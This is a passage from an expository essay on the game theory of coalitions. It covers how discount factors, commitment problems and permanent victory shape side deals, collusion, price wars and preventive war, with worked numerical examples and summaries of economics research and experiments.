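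Threats about the future also work better on patient members. *Evolution of Impatience*, a study of when short-sightedness can be an advantage, describes a game in which one player chooses whether to give a gift that lowers its own payoff, and the opponent chooses whether to drown that player in burning oil. A credible threat of future burning can force a patient player to give, but not an impatient one, because an impatient player does not care about what happens later. Milder threats work the same way. Suppose the leader demands a concession that lowers a member's payoff by 2 now, and threatens to lower its payoff by 0.5 in every later period if it refuses. If the member believes the threat, it gives in once its δ exceeds 0.8.

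### Risks to the coalition and risks to the promise

Multiplying δ by the chance of continuation is correct only if the same event would end both the coalition's benefits and the leader's payments. Often one would end without the other. A coalition may collapse because another member leaves, while the leader keeps paying the members it has already won over. Or the leader may stop paying after some years.

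A member with δ = 0.99 faces an offer with b = 8, c = 3, r = 5 and s = 0. With no risk of an ending, it holds firm as long as q is at most 0.59. A 5 per cent chance in each period that everything ends lowers this limit slightly, to 0.54. If the 5 per cent risk instead applies only to the coalition, and a loyal member gets s in every period after a collapse, the value of holding firm drops from 3 to about 0.5 and the member defects once q exceeds about 0.09. The drop is large because a patient member cares about distant periods, and the coalition will probably have collapsed before most of them.

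The opposite happens if the coalition is secure but the promise can fail at any time. Suppose that before each later payment there is a 5 per cent chance that the leader permanently stops paying. On average the member would receive nineteen payments. Defecting is worth about 3.7 to a member with δ = 0.9, who therefore takes the deal, but only about 0.9 to a member with δ = 0.99, because so much of what that member cares about comes after the payments have stopped.

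Two coalition members can agree about every risk and still disagree about a side deal, because the more patient one gives more weight to whichever arrangement is likely to last longer.

### When members differ in patience

Members of a real coalition are unlikely to share one discount factor. In *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, Obara and Zincenko (2017) give two reasons why firms' discount factors would differ. Some firms pay higher interest, and some have managers whose pay or careers depend on quick results. Governments differ in similar ways, since some pay higher interest and some face an election sooner.

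Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* that two players with different discount factors can both gain by trading payoffs over time, with the impatient player taking more of its payoff early and the patient one taking more of its payoff late. The result can be better for both than any fixed mix of stage-game outcomes. Kochov and Song (2020) point out in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting* that there are no such gains in a symmetric game between players with the same standard preferences.

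In the game that Agranov and colleagues used, two players who coordinate receive 6 and 1 in each round, and they choose who gets the 6. Suppose one player is impatient (δ = 0.3) and the other is patient (δ = 0.9). If they alternate, with the impatient player taking the 6 first, their normalised payoffs are about 4.8 and 3.4. If the impatient player instead takes the 6 for two rounds and the patient player takes it ever after, they get about 5.6 and 5.1. Both do better, and their payoffs sum to about 10.6, although no round pays more than 7 in total.

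People readily find such trades when they can talk. In the experiment, with 204 participants, pairs chatted before each game. When the discount factors were 0.3 and 0.9, 93 per cent of the later games followed this pattern. The impatient player usually took the high payoff for three rounds, one more than in the most efficient plan. When both players had a discount factor of 0.9, they took turns in 91 per cent of games.

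The trade would be harder to sustain in a coalition than in this game. Here neither player can gain by breaking the agreement in any round, because a player earns nothing when the two fail to coordinate, whereas a coalition member can take the leader's money and then break the agreement. The experimenters also kept both players choosing after one of them had stopped earning, without telling them, so the patient player never lost the partner who was meant to repay them. A government that is impatient because it may soon fall cannot assure its partner that it will still be there to repay.

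### What the leader can do with these differences

The leader can make the same kind of trade by giving impatient members cash and patient members promises. Suppose it wants to win over two members, one with δ = 0.5 and the other with δ = 0.9. Both have c = 3 and s = 0. The leader and both members estimate q at 0.8, and the leader's own δ is 0.8. The table shows what each method would cost the leader, with expected future payments discounted to the present.

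| Member | One payment now, no promise | Nothing now, payments promised for every later period |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| δ = 0.9 | 30.0 | 13.3 |

Paying the impatient member in cash and the patient one with a promise would cost the leader 19.3, compared with 36 for paying both in cash and 37.3 for promising both. The mix saves money because the leader's patience lies between theirs. A leader more patient than either member would find promises expensive if it meant to keep them. Promises would cost little if the leader planned to break them, so members need a reason to believe it.

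### What the coalition can do with them

A coalition can also treat its members differently. With b = 8 and no believable promise, the minimum payoff that keeps a member is again 0.8 for a patient member (δ = 0.9) and 4 for an impatient one (δ = 0.5). If two patient members and one impatient member each received 3, the impatient one would leave. If they can shift burdens freely, the same total of 9 is more than enough to keep all three, because their minimums add up to only 5.6. A believable promise raises these minimums. With r = 5, they add up to more than 9 once q is above about 0.30, and no division of the burdens will then keep all three.

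A version of this condition applies to firms that collude on price. With n firms, collusion is possible if the average discount factor is above (n − 1)/n, and impossible if it is below. Harrington showed this in *Collusion among asymmetric firms* (1989) for agreements that stay the same over time, and Obara and Zincenko later extended the result to all equilibria. Any firm can undercut the others and take one period's entire profit, so a firm with discount factor δ will collude only if its steady share of the market is at least 1 − δ. These shares cannot add up to more than 1. Firms with discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 need shares of at least 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so they can collude if the patient firms accept smaller shares. With equal shares, the impatient firm would cheat.

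However, the concession has to continue. *Equilibrium Restoration in a Class of Tolerant Strategies* (Balanquit, 2011) examines a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. Grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation if one player's discount factor δ is below 1/3. A patient partner can still restore cooperation by letting the impatient player defect every other round, provided the impatient player's δ is at least about 0.26 and the patient player's is at least about 0.77. Allowing only one round of defection before permanent cooperation never works, because the impatient player then faces the same temptation as before.

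The efficient way to trade payoffs across time is to give an impatient member its rewards early, but once it has them, it has little to lose by leaving. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many trades which would leave both players above their minmax payoffs cannot be sustained by any equilibrium, however patient the players are.

In studies of cartels, the two considerations have opposite effects. In the model in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu 2024), the less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually cede it to the more patient ones. In *Leader-Driven Collusion* (2026), Ortner looks for the arrangement that is best for a cartel's organiser, which is at least as patient as its competitors. With three or more firms, the competitors receive nothing at first and a steady share later. They accept the wait because the price starts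 low, which leaves little to gain by undercutting. Ortner notes that in several vitamin cartels the larger firms agreed to cede market share over time to smaller ones, to get them to join and keep them from defecting.

Differences in patience may also make it easier to punish a defector when all members receive the same payoffs, the case in which Fudenberg and Maskin's result fails. *A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Takahashi, 2012) requires only that no two players have equivalent preferences over the whole repeated game. Members with identical payoffs in every round can meet this condition if their discount factors differ, because a bad year followed by good ones hurts the impatient member more. *On the feasible payoff set of two-player repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Fujishige, 2013) shows that longer games also allow two players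 to make more flexible trades. This result concerns how long the game lasts, not how far ahead members plan, so those with short planning horizons might not see the opportunities.

The leader keeps one advantage over the coalition when bidding for an impatient member. If a single defection by a pivotal member decides the contest, the leader has to buy that member only once, while the coalition must keep it in every period. Suppose the leader adds 2 to its cash offer to a member with δ = 0.5. The partners must then add 1 to that member's payoff in this and every later period, which costs them the equivalent of 10 today if their own δ is 0.9. If the member's δ is also 0.9, the partners can match the offer with 0.2 per period, equivalent to 2 today, so they and the leader bid on equal terms. The leader therefore has more reason to use promises when bidding for patient members.

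## Whether the leader would keep its promises after winning

So far q, the probability that the leader keeps its word, has been taken as given. A member that has to estimate q cannot rely much on the leader's past conduct, because the deal changes what the leader gains from honesty. Napoleon let Prussia have Hanover in 1806 and within months was offering it to Britain. The member needs to work out what the leader would lose if it stopped paying after winning.

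### What a member gives up by accepting

A pivotal member can respond to a broken promise by staying in the coalition and helping to stop the leader, but only until it accepts a side deal. Once it accepts, its partners lose and it faces the leader alone. This creates a *commitment problem* in which both sides might prefer the deal to further conflict, but the leader will later have a reason to break it and nobody will be able to stop the leader from doing so.

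The problem can arise without bad faith. In Fearon's argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), states know each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. They still distrust each other because of the situation they will face later. In 1914, Austria and Germany feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once stronger, Russia could have pushed forward anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it.

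Daron Acemoglu made a similar argument about political power in general in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The political Coase theorem holds that, without transaction costs, parties should agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is divided among them. Acemoglu objects that whoever holds power cannot sign a binding contract about how to use it, because there is no higher authority to enforce one. A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, broadly supports him, since players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves.

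Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives an upper limit on what a party that is about to grow stronger can credibly offer. Two players divide a pie of size 1 in every period. Either can use force to secure part of the whole stream for itself, although force destroys some of the pie. The player that is growing stronger can hand over all of this period's pie. For later periods it can credibly promise only what remains after its own secured part, because it would never settle for less than it could take. If B is the value of the whole stream and M is what this player will be able to secure next period, its best credible offer is worth

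1 + δ(B − M).

With δ = 0.9, B is 10. If the leader could secure only 4 next period, it could make an offer worth up to 6.4. If the member's departure lets it secure 9, its best offer is worth 1.9, and more than half of that is the immediate payment. Greater patience makes the best offer a smaller share of B. With δ = 0.99, B is 100, and a leader that can secure nine-tenths of it can offer at most 10.9. That is 10.9% of B, down from 19%, because the immediate payment is now a smaller fraction of B.

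### When the leader gains by paying

The leader's decision to keep paying is a repeated game of its own. Suppose the member cooperates in each period, by trading, supplying troops or just staying quiet, and the leader then decides whether to pay r. Let g be what this cooperation is worth to the leader per period, beyond anything it could take from the member by force. If the leader stops paying, the member stops cooperating. The leader saves r today and loses g − r in every later period. Writing δ_L for the leader's discount factor, it keeps paying as long as

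r ≤ δ_L × g.

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, studies agreements that the parties must enforce themselves in this way. He finds that the best ones can often be simple and stationary, like the fixed r here, but that self-enforcement limits how much compensation a party can promise.

Victory usually lowers g. During the contest, a member's neutrality may be worth a great deal to the leader because the member could return to the coalition. After victory, there is no coalition to return to, and the leader can take some of what it wants by force and may find someone else to supply the rest. Suppose g is 10 during the contest and 4 after victory. With δ_L = 0.8, the leader would pay up to 8 per period if the contest went on indefinitely, but only 3.2 after victory. A more patient leader, with δ_L = 0.99, would pay up to 3.96 after victory. No leader, however patient, would keep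 paying 5 for cooperation worth 4. Greater patience therefore makes a promise more credible only if the promised payment is less than g after victory.

Even if g is high just after victory, the leader may expect it to fall. The leader might, for example, be training its own officials to run the ports that the member now runs. If the member has a 10 per cent chance of becoming dispensable in each period, a leader with δ_L = 0.95 behaves as though its discount factor were about 0.86.

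A member cannot observe g in advance, which is one reason q lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the member believes that g after victory is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and that δ_L is 0.9. The leader will pay 5 per period only if g is at least 5.6, so q is 0.44. The table gives q for other promises.

| Promised payment r | Probability q that the leader pays | Expected payment qr |
|---|---|---|
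| 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.22 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

When q was fixed, the leader could make its offer far more tempting by doubling r. Here a larger promise is also harder to believe, and no promise has an expected value above 2.25 per period. Even with a perfectly patient leader, the maximum would be only 2.5. An extremely patient member with c = 3 and s = 0 would therefore refuse every promise. To win it over, the leader would have to make breaking its promise worse for itself.

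### Payment in stages

The leader can pay in instalments as the member delivers its help. Suppose the help is worth 30 to the leader and the price is 20. If the member delivers everything first, the leader saves 20 by cheating. Suppose instead that they split the exchange into ten steps, and in each step the member delivers help worth 3 before the leader pays 2. By cheating at the first step, the leader saves 2 but loses the nine remaining steps, each of which would have brought it a net gain of 1.

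Near the end, the leader again has a reason to cheat, because skipping the ninth payment saves 2 and forfeits only 1. A member that foresees this will not make the last two deliveries, so the leader has no reason to pay for the eighth, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier step. The parties can avoid this by leaving the number of steps open. Instalments also help little when the decisive act cannot be divided, since a pivotal member that stands aside for a single campaign may have given the leader everything it needed.

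The timing of the payments matters too. Ray's *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* considers a principal who can commit to the current agreement and an agent who can renege on it. In every efficient sequence of self-enforcing agreements, the terms eventually become as good for the agent as any such sequence allows. An agent that expects better terms later has a reason not to renege now. In a side deal, the leader is the party that can renege. If Ray's result carries over, a self-enforcing schedule would treat the member well early and then shift in the leader's favour. The deal that appeals mainly to patient members does the opposite, giving them little now and a lot later.

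### Arms, territory and hostages

A member that keeps its army and fortresses can still inflict losses on a leader that breaks its promises. This raises g, which counts only what the leader could not take by force. The leader can also limit its own gains. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as this kind of restraint. Other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them gain too, and in his view a state that did so gave them less reason to attack it.

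What the member keeps may protect it only for a while. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which one state repeatedly demands territory from another, and each concession improves its odds in a later war. If the odds change smoothly, the two never fight, because each demand leaves the defender just willing to give in. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the whole territory yields 1 per period, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and a war would cost the defender 2. A defender that starts with half the territory then gives up 0.02 in each of the first fifteen periods. That leaves it with a fifth, which is too little to make a war worth its cost, so it surrenders the rest in the sixteenth.

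If the territory is strategically important, a single concession may change the odds at once. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. A member should be wary of a side deal that requires it to give up a mountain pass or a naval base, since it would lose one of its few means of enforcing the rest of the deal.

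The leader could also give the member a hostage, something the member may keep or destroy if the payments stop. Rulers once sent their sons to a rival's court as hostages. If the member's cooperation is worth nothing after victory, the hostage must be worth at least as much to the leader as all the payments it would save by cheating. With r = 5, that is 25 for a leader with δ_L = 0.8 and 100 for one with δ_L = 0.95. Patience makes the leader's promise less credible here, because a patient leader gains more from ending the payments for good. The member must also be able to hold on to the hostage, and a victorious leader may be strong enough to take it back.

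### Outside guarantors

Fearon's commitment problem arises because no third party can guarantee the agreement. An outside guarantor could solve it only if it were strong enough to act against the leader after the leader had won. If the leader has just beaten the strongest coalition its opponents could assemble, there may be no such power left.

The guarantor also needs a reason to act. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* notes that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement", although models of individual relationships usually leave out the enforcer's incentives. The leader can offer the guarantor a side deal too. A member would have less need of a guarantor if it could verify the leader's intentions directly. Players can do this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), where they submit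 computer programs that can respond to each other's code, but a government has no such code for others to inspect.

### A reputation with members not yet bought

A leader that still has other members to win over may keep its first promises to make later ones believable. Suppose it needs three members to stand aside and approaches one each year, promising each r in every later year. Everyone can see whether it pays, and once it has won, the members' cooperation is worth less to it than r.

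Once the third member accepts, the leader has no one left to persuade, so it stops paying all three. The third member foresees this and will accept only cash. Since a good record won't help the leader win over the third member, the leader has no reason to keep paying once the second has accepted. The second member therefore also insists on cash, and by the same reasoning so does the first. The chain store in Rasmusen's example, from Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox (1978), fails to deter its rivals for the same reason.

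If every member is pivotal, the leader wins as soon as one accepts a side deal, so it has no later members to persuade by keeping its promise. Reputation can support a side deal only when the coalition could survive losing its first member or two, or when the leader expects to need other partners after this contest.

The unravelling depends on everyone knowing which member is the last. If the leader always expects that it may need one more, it always has some reason to keep its word. But every purchase adds to the payments it owes each period. A leader that has bought five members at r = 5 pays 25 per period to stay trustworthy, and if few members remain to be bought, their trust may be worth less than that.

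Doubt about the leader's character can also delay the unravelling, much as Fudenberg and Maskin's "crazy" types delay it among coalition members. If members think there is a small chance that the leader is honest, a dishonest leader has reason to act like an honest one until it has bought nearly everyone it needs. A record of kept promises is then weak evidence of honesty, because both kinds of leader would have one. Members that accept early can still collect payments for some time, and these are worth more to impatient members. In the offer with b = 8, c = 3, s = 0 and r = 5, suppose the payments stop after ten periods. A member with δ = 0.7 values the deal at about 5.8 and accepts, although it would have refused the cash alone. A member with δ = 0.99 values the deal at only about 0.55.

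Members that have already accepted side deals might protect one another by all withdrawing their cooperation if the leader cheats any of them. Suppose the leader has δ_L = 0.95 and owes two members 5 each. After victory, one member's cooperation is worth 10 to the leader and the other's is worth 1. On its own, the less useful member could not count on being paid more than 0.95. If both would stop cooperating whenever either went unpaid, the leader would pay them both, because the total payment of 10 is less than the 0.95 × 11, or 10.45, that it would lose by cheating. With equally useful members, joint punishment adds nothing, because a leader that profits from cheating one would also profit from cheating them all at once.

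The leader could try to escape joint punishment through another side deal, paying the more useful member a little extra to ignore the other's complaint. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, find that such one-to-one renegotiation does not weaken joint punishment when one principal deals with many agents who can communicate with each other. A leader that plans to cheat therefore has a reason to keep its new clients from talking to each other.

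### Promises to those outside the negotiation

After a victory, the leader and its closest partners will probably decide together how to run the new order, and they will revisit the arrangement from time to time. A member that took a side deal may have no part in those talks. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson 2025, preliminary draft) studies what such a group can promise to those outside it.

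In their model, a fixed set of "insiders" negotiates a plan for everyone, including the "outsiders". The insiders' only power is that all players coordinate on the plan they choose. In each period, the insiders can renegotiate with some probability. Players may then make transfers to one another, they all choose their actions, and they can make further payments at the end of the period. All players observe everything that happens in the game.

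Miller and Watson assume that the insiders never settle for a plan if another workable one would make all of them better off, so the outsiders' prospects must be the same at every renegotiation, whatever they did before. If the insiders can demand payments from outsiders, they will charge them until the outsiders are left with the least that any equilibrium gives them, whatever their past service. If they cannot, then treating outsiders better after good service than after poor service means prescribing different actions in the two cases. When effort has diminishing returns, and under a further technical condition on the gains from cheating, the insiders would do better with an average of the two plans, so they would switch to it. A reward that insiders promise an outsider therefore cannot last beyond the next renegotiation.

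Insiders that renegotiate every period can still credibly promise to pay an outsider at the end of the same period, after the outsider has done its part, because an insider that fails to pay can expect the others to treat it worse in later periods. With only one insider, nobody could impose that penalty. The model therefore implies that a leader that rules alone and reconsiders its plans every period cannot credibly promise an outsider even that payment. A leader that depends on powerful partners can promise somewhat more.

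When renegotiation is less frequent, the promises last longer, but still not long enough to be worth much to a patient member. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of renegotiation before each later payment, r is 5, and the member gets nothing after renegotiation. The promised payments are worth about 0.19 per period to a member with δ = 0.99, compared with 4.95 if they were certain to continue. They are worth about 1.9 to a member with δ = 0.7.

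Insiders can reward each other over much longer periods. The later abstract by Watson and Miller (2026) describes a long-term contract among insiders and a shorter-term one with outsiders, who cannot claim a share of the surplus when the insiders negotiate. A member considering a side deal would therefore do better to ask for a seat in the leader's councils than for a larger r, provided it could keep the seat after the victory. The set of insiders never changes in the model, and the draft leaves for future work the question of how it might expand.

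### Whether the coalition would keep its own promises

The member compares the leader's offer with c, and part of c may also depend on a promise. Stronger partners might promise to share captured territory, pay for reconstruction or keep their markets open to the member after the war. Suppose these benefits make up 1 of the 3 that the member expects per period, and the member thinks its partners are 50 per cent likely to provide them. Its c is then 2.5. With b = 8, r = 5 and s = 0, the highest q at which a member with δ = 0.9 holds firm falls from 0.49 to 0.38.

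Stronger partners face the same constraint as the leader. They keep supporting the member as long as what they give up to do so is no more than their own discount factor times the value of its cooperation. While the leader remains dangerous, a pivotal member's cooperation is worth a lot, so its partners have good reason to keep supporting it. Once they have destroyed the leader's power, they need the member less, and the strongest of them may become the next power everyone fears. The coalition's promises are therefore more believable if it expects to contain the leader for a long time than if it expects to defeat the leader completely.

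Small members that have no say in the coalition's decisions are outsiders in Miller and Watson's sense. In the draft's main example, a group of nations negotiates cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. An outsider makes larger cuts than an otherwise identical insider and ends up with a lower payoff, because the insiders pay it just enough to make the extra cuts worthwhile. A small member of a coalition against a leader might likewise contribute heavily in return for current subsidies, with little reason to expect a share of the gains after the war.

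But much of c does not depend on the partners' honesty, because the coalition cannot withhold the benefit of keeping the leader from winning. Each member also keeps its own forces, and as long as no partner dominates the rest, if some partners cheat a member, it can seek support from the others. A member that has helped the leader win completely has no one else to ask for support.

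## When victory is permanent: why patience can lead to conflict or betrayal

A complete victory by the leader ends the repeated game, so the contest is a *stochastic game*. In such a game, the situation, called the *state*, can change from one period to the next, partly because of what the players do. A state is *absorbing* if the players can never leave it. Complete victory is an absorbing state in which the winner keeps the prize and the losers can no longer resist.

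A player with δ = 0.99 values a one-off gain of 5 from cheating its partners at only 0.05 on the normalised scale, so grim trigger can easily deter cheating. But if cheating wins the contest and brings an extra 5 in every later period, the player values that gain at 4.95, and the partners who were supposed to punish the cheat may no longer be able to.

Permanent endings can also undermine the usual argument for building a reputation. A patient player can normally use the early periods to prove that it is tough, because those periods make up little of its total payoff. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies a long-lived player that may have to leave the game permanently, like a chain store that a successful rival displaces. If every period carries a real risk of exit, the player's effective δ stays well below 1 however patient it is. Luo finds that a reputation may then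 be worthless, but that it still has value if the effective δ is high enough and opponents with the same beliefs about the player always act the same way.

### Rivals who arm against each other

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that caring more about the future can make a conflict more wasteful. In their model, waste also increases when players start with more resources, when those resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. However, the players cannot settle peacefully.

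In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) model two identical rivals who compete for a prize in every period and can either settle or fight. Both pay for arms because they cannot make a binding agreement to disarm. If they settle, they divide the prize and arm again next period. Fighting destroys part of the current prize. The winner takes the rest, then receives the whole prize in every later period without needing arms, while the loser gets nothing.

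Let D be the value that a fight destroys and E the two sides' combined spending on arms per period. Fighting costs the pair D once and saves them E in every later period, a saving worth δE/(1 − δ) today. They fight if the saving is larger than the damage, which means

δ > D / (D + E).

With D = 30 and E = 60, the threshold is 1/3. The model lets either side pay the other any amount to keep the peace. Above the threshold, though, no payment can leave both sides better off than fighting, because an armed peace costs them more in total than a war.

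The threshold assumes that spending on arms is fixed. When the rivals choose how much to spend, patience makes peace even harder, because patient players value a permanent victory more and arm more heavily to win it. If a fight destroys half of one period's prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the arms each side buys. By McBride and Skaperdas's formula, when arms are at their most effective, the rivals can keep the peace only if δ is at most about 0.44.

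Disarmament would be better for both sides than either war or armed peace. Grim trigger cannot support it here, because an eliminated loser cannot punish anyone. A working-paper version, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009), makes a more cautious claim about related games. If disarmament could be an equilibrium in those games, war would probably also be an equilibrium for at least some discount factors, and players might choose war because its strategies are simpler.

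The result also holds when no single battle is decisive. In *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, an earlier study by the same two economists, a side drops out only after losing a series of smaller conflicts, and higher discount factors still make war more likely.

### A test with students

McBride and Skaperdas tested the fixed-arms version on 72 students in Los Angeles. In each match, two students competed for 100 points per round, and each chose once between "split" and "flip". If both chose "split", each received 20 points in every round, half the prize minus 30 for arms. If either chose "flip", the computer picked a winner at random. The winner received 40 points in the first round and the loser lost 30. In any later rounds, the winner received 100 and the loser nothing.

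The experimenters varied the probability that the match would continue after each round. The table gives each student's expected points, the share of choices that were flips and the share of pairs that settled.

| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Students choosing to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
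| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Both students had to agree to settle, so settlements became rare once most students wanted to flip. The overall difference between the two longer matches was not statistically significant, although flipping paid far better in the longest ones. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked the risk.

The students chose only once per match, so they could not try conditional strategies like grim trigger. They also had no option to disarm, which would have given each of them 100 expected points in the middle treatment. The experiment therefore shows that many people will gamble for a lasting advantage, but it does not rule out that repeated play could have kept them from fighting. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* had found the opposite effect with the same continuation probabilities in an ordinary repeated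 Prisoner's Dilemma, where a longer future reduced opportunism.

### Firms that can drive each other out of business

*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) examines when firms that could share a market will instead fight until only one is left. One example is the price war over steamboat traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan in 1824–1826. A line run by Cornelius Vanderbilt at one point carried passengers for free and gave them dinner, and its poorer competitor collapsed.

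Each firm in the model has a level of financial strength that everyone can see, and it changes partly by chance. A firm can go bankrupt if its profits stay low for long enough, and a bankrupt firm never returns. Firms that share the cartel's profits are safe from bankruptcy, but any firm can start a price war and try to outlast the others. Because financial strength keeps changing, a firm that survives will eventually be strong while its rivals are weak.

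Suppose two firms can earn 100 per period as a cartel, a monopolist could also earn 100, and a firm at its strongest would win a price war against a weak rival 70 per cent of the time. For a very patient firm, starting a price war when it is strongest is worth about 70 per period, since the losses during the war hardly count. If the firms never fight, each will eventually be in that position, and a very patient firm is willing to wait for it. Each must therefore expect at least about 70 per period from the cartel, which cannot give both firms that much because it has only 100 to divide.

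The weaker firm cannot buy peace by promising the stronger one most of the future profits, because once it became strong itself, it would rather fight than keep paying. The stronger firm foresees this and attacks while it has the advantage. Wiseman proves that when firms are patient enough, every Nash equilibrium leads to a price war that leaves at most one firm, and that this happens almost at once in discounted time. The war may last many periods, but they make up a tiny part of a patient firm's total discounted payoff.

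Folk theorems for stochastic games don't rule out patience leading to conflict or betrayal. They require that the payoffs very patient players can reach in equilibrium do not depend on the starting state. Bankruptcy violates this, because a bankrupt firm gets nothing however patient everyone is.

### When the firms can still collude

Wiseman's result holds only if a firm in the best possible position expects more from a price war than from an equal share of the cartel's profits. This condition may fail if the firms earn more together than any of them could alone. If the two firms could earn 150 as a cartel but a monopolist only 100, an equal share would be 75, and a 70 per cent chance of winning would no longer justify a war. In another of Wiseman's examples, two sellers at opposite ends of a market each serve their own half and together earn twice what one could earn alone, so no chance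 of victory is high enough to rule out collusion.

The result also assumes that no new firms can enter the market. If they can enter at a small cost, a lone survivor may face one challenger after another, each hoping to win a price war. A newcomer has much worse odds against several established firms that threaten to fight it together. Wiseman shows that a large enough group of patient firms can then collude and keep others out, although other equilibria may have lower prices. The threat of entry helps the cartel because it makes a monopolist's victory less secure and gives the firms a reason to keep each other in the market.

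Impatience can also help sustain collusion, because a price war costs a firm profits now in return for a monopoly later. But a firm that is too impatient will undercut its partners for a quick gain. A simple example in Coloma's *Un modelo integrado de depredación y colusión* shows both limits. Two firms each earn 1/2 per period if they collude. A firm that undercuts its partner earns 1 now and nothing later, a discounted average of 1 − δ per period. A firm that destroys its partner loses 1 now and earns 1 in every later period, an average of 2δ − 1. Collusion is an equilibrium when δ lies between 1/2 and 3/4. Below that range a firm earns more by undercutting its partner, and above it by destroying its partner. Victory is certain and takes one period in this example, so the upper limit would be different in a longer or riskier fight.

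For firms of intermediate patience, dividing the profits unequally may also prevent a war. Wiseman gives an example in which the firms cannot collude if they share profits equally, but can if the stronger one always takes 90 per cent. In another, they collude while their strengths are equal and fight as soon as one gains an advantage.

Wiseman suggests applying the model to states whose military strength varies. Powell argued that rapid shifts in military power lead to war, but that differences in economic growth are too small to produce such shifts. In Wiseman's model, gradual shifts can also lead to war, because very patient states may fight now if they expect the balance of power to move a long way eventually.

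### A rival that is about to grow stronger

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tests a case in which one side knows its position is about to worsen. The experiment uses a model of preventive war from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In each period, a rising player proposes how to divide a resource worth 1, and a declining player accepts or fights. A fight reduces each player's payoff by 0.2, and the winner keeps the whole resource for the rest of the game. The rising player's chance of winning a fight is 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in every later one.

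With a 0.7 chance that the game continues after each period, the declining player expects about 2.13 from fighting at once. If it accepts an offer instead, the rising player will offer it only 0.24 in each later period, just enough to prevent a fight once the odds have shifted. Even if the declining player receives the entire resource in the first period, peace is worth only 1.56, so it fights. When the chance of continuation is 0.3, an immediate fight is worth 0.8, and a first offer of about 0.73 is enough to keep the peace. No offer prevents war when the chance of continuation is above 0.5.

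War happens here because the rising player cannot pay enough in the first period to make up for its later advantage. If it could borrow against its future gains, it could buy peace. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, the two sides fight to escape the cost of arms, and larger payments would not help.

Tingley assigned 36 students to each continuation probability. They played against a series of anonymous partners and then repeated the sequence. The first time through, the declining players rejected 54 per cent of opening offers with the longer future and 55 per cent with the shorter one. The second time, they rejected 63 per cent with the longer future and 51 per cent with the shorter one, a difference that was only weakly significant (p = 0.08).

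Low offers explain part of this. With the shorter future, the average opening offer in the second sequence was only 0.63, so a declining player often had good reason to reject it. The difference was much clearer among offers of at least 0.7. Players rejected 61 per cent of these when the future was long and 35 per cent when it was short. The evidence for the theory is therefore stronger among experienced players who received reasonable offers.

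### Holding out for better terms

Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a long future can also make agreement harder among partners who would all gain from cooperating, because it gives them more reason to hold out for better terms. In his model, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then enforce it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggests that this bargaining problem may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation.

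Suppose two coalition members disagree about which of them should supply most of the troops. Each loses 3 if they go another period without an agreement, and the member that gets its way gains 1 in every later period. A member with δ = 0.7 gives in, since even if its partner were certain to give in next period, winning would be worth only about 2.3. A member with δ = 0.9 holds out if it thinks its partner is at least 33 per cent likely to give in next period. With δ = 0.99, a 3 per cent chance is enough.

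Holding out is more dangerous when the leader could win permanently during the delay. Suppose each period of delay carries a 10 per cent risk of defeat, which would leave the member with nothing, while agreeing on the worse terms would remove the danger and give it 3 in each later period. The member with δ = 0.99 now holds out only if it thinks its partner is at least about 37 per cent likely to give in. If the risk of defeat is above 25 per cent, no member holds out, however patient. Patient members are therefore most likely to quarrel over terms while the leader still seems far from winning.

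### What carries over to a coalition

These models mostly concern direct rivals rather than third parties offered a side deal. The firms in Wiseman's market all want to be the sole survivor, and the players in the two experiments compete for the same prize. A coalition member usually has no chance of becoming the hegemon and must decide which side to help. Patience might therefore make a war between the leader and the coalition more likely without making any member less loyal.

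Wiseman extends the result to a broader class of games in which any player can end the game when conditions allow. One possible example is an employer who tries to break a strike by making short-lived offers of higher wages to one worker after another. Very patient players cannot keep such a game going if the best payoffs each could get by ending it add up to more than they can share by continuing.

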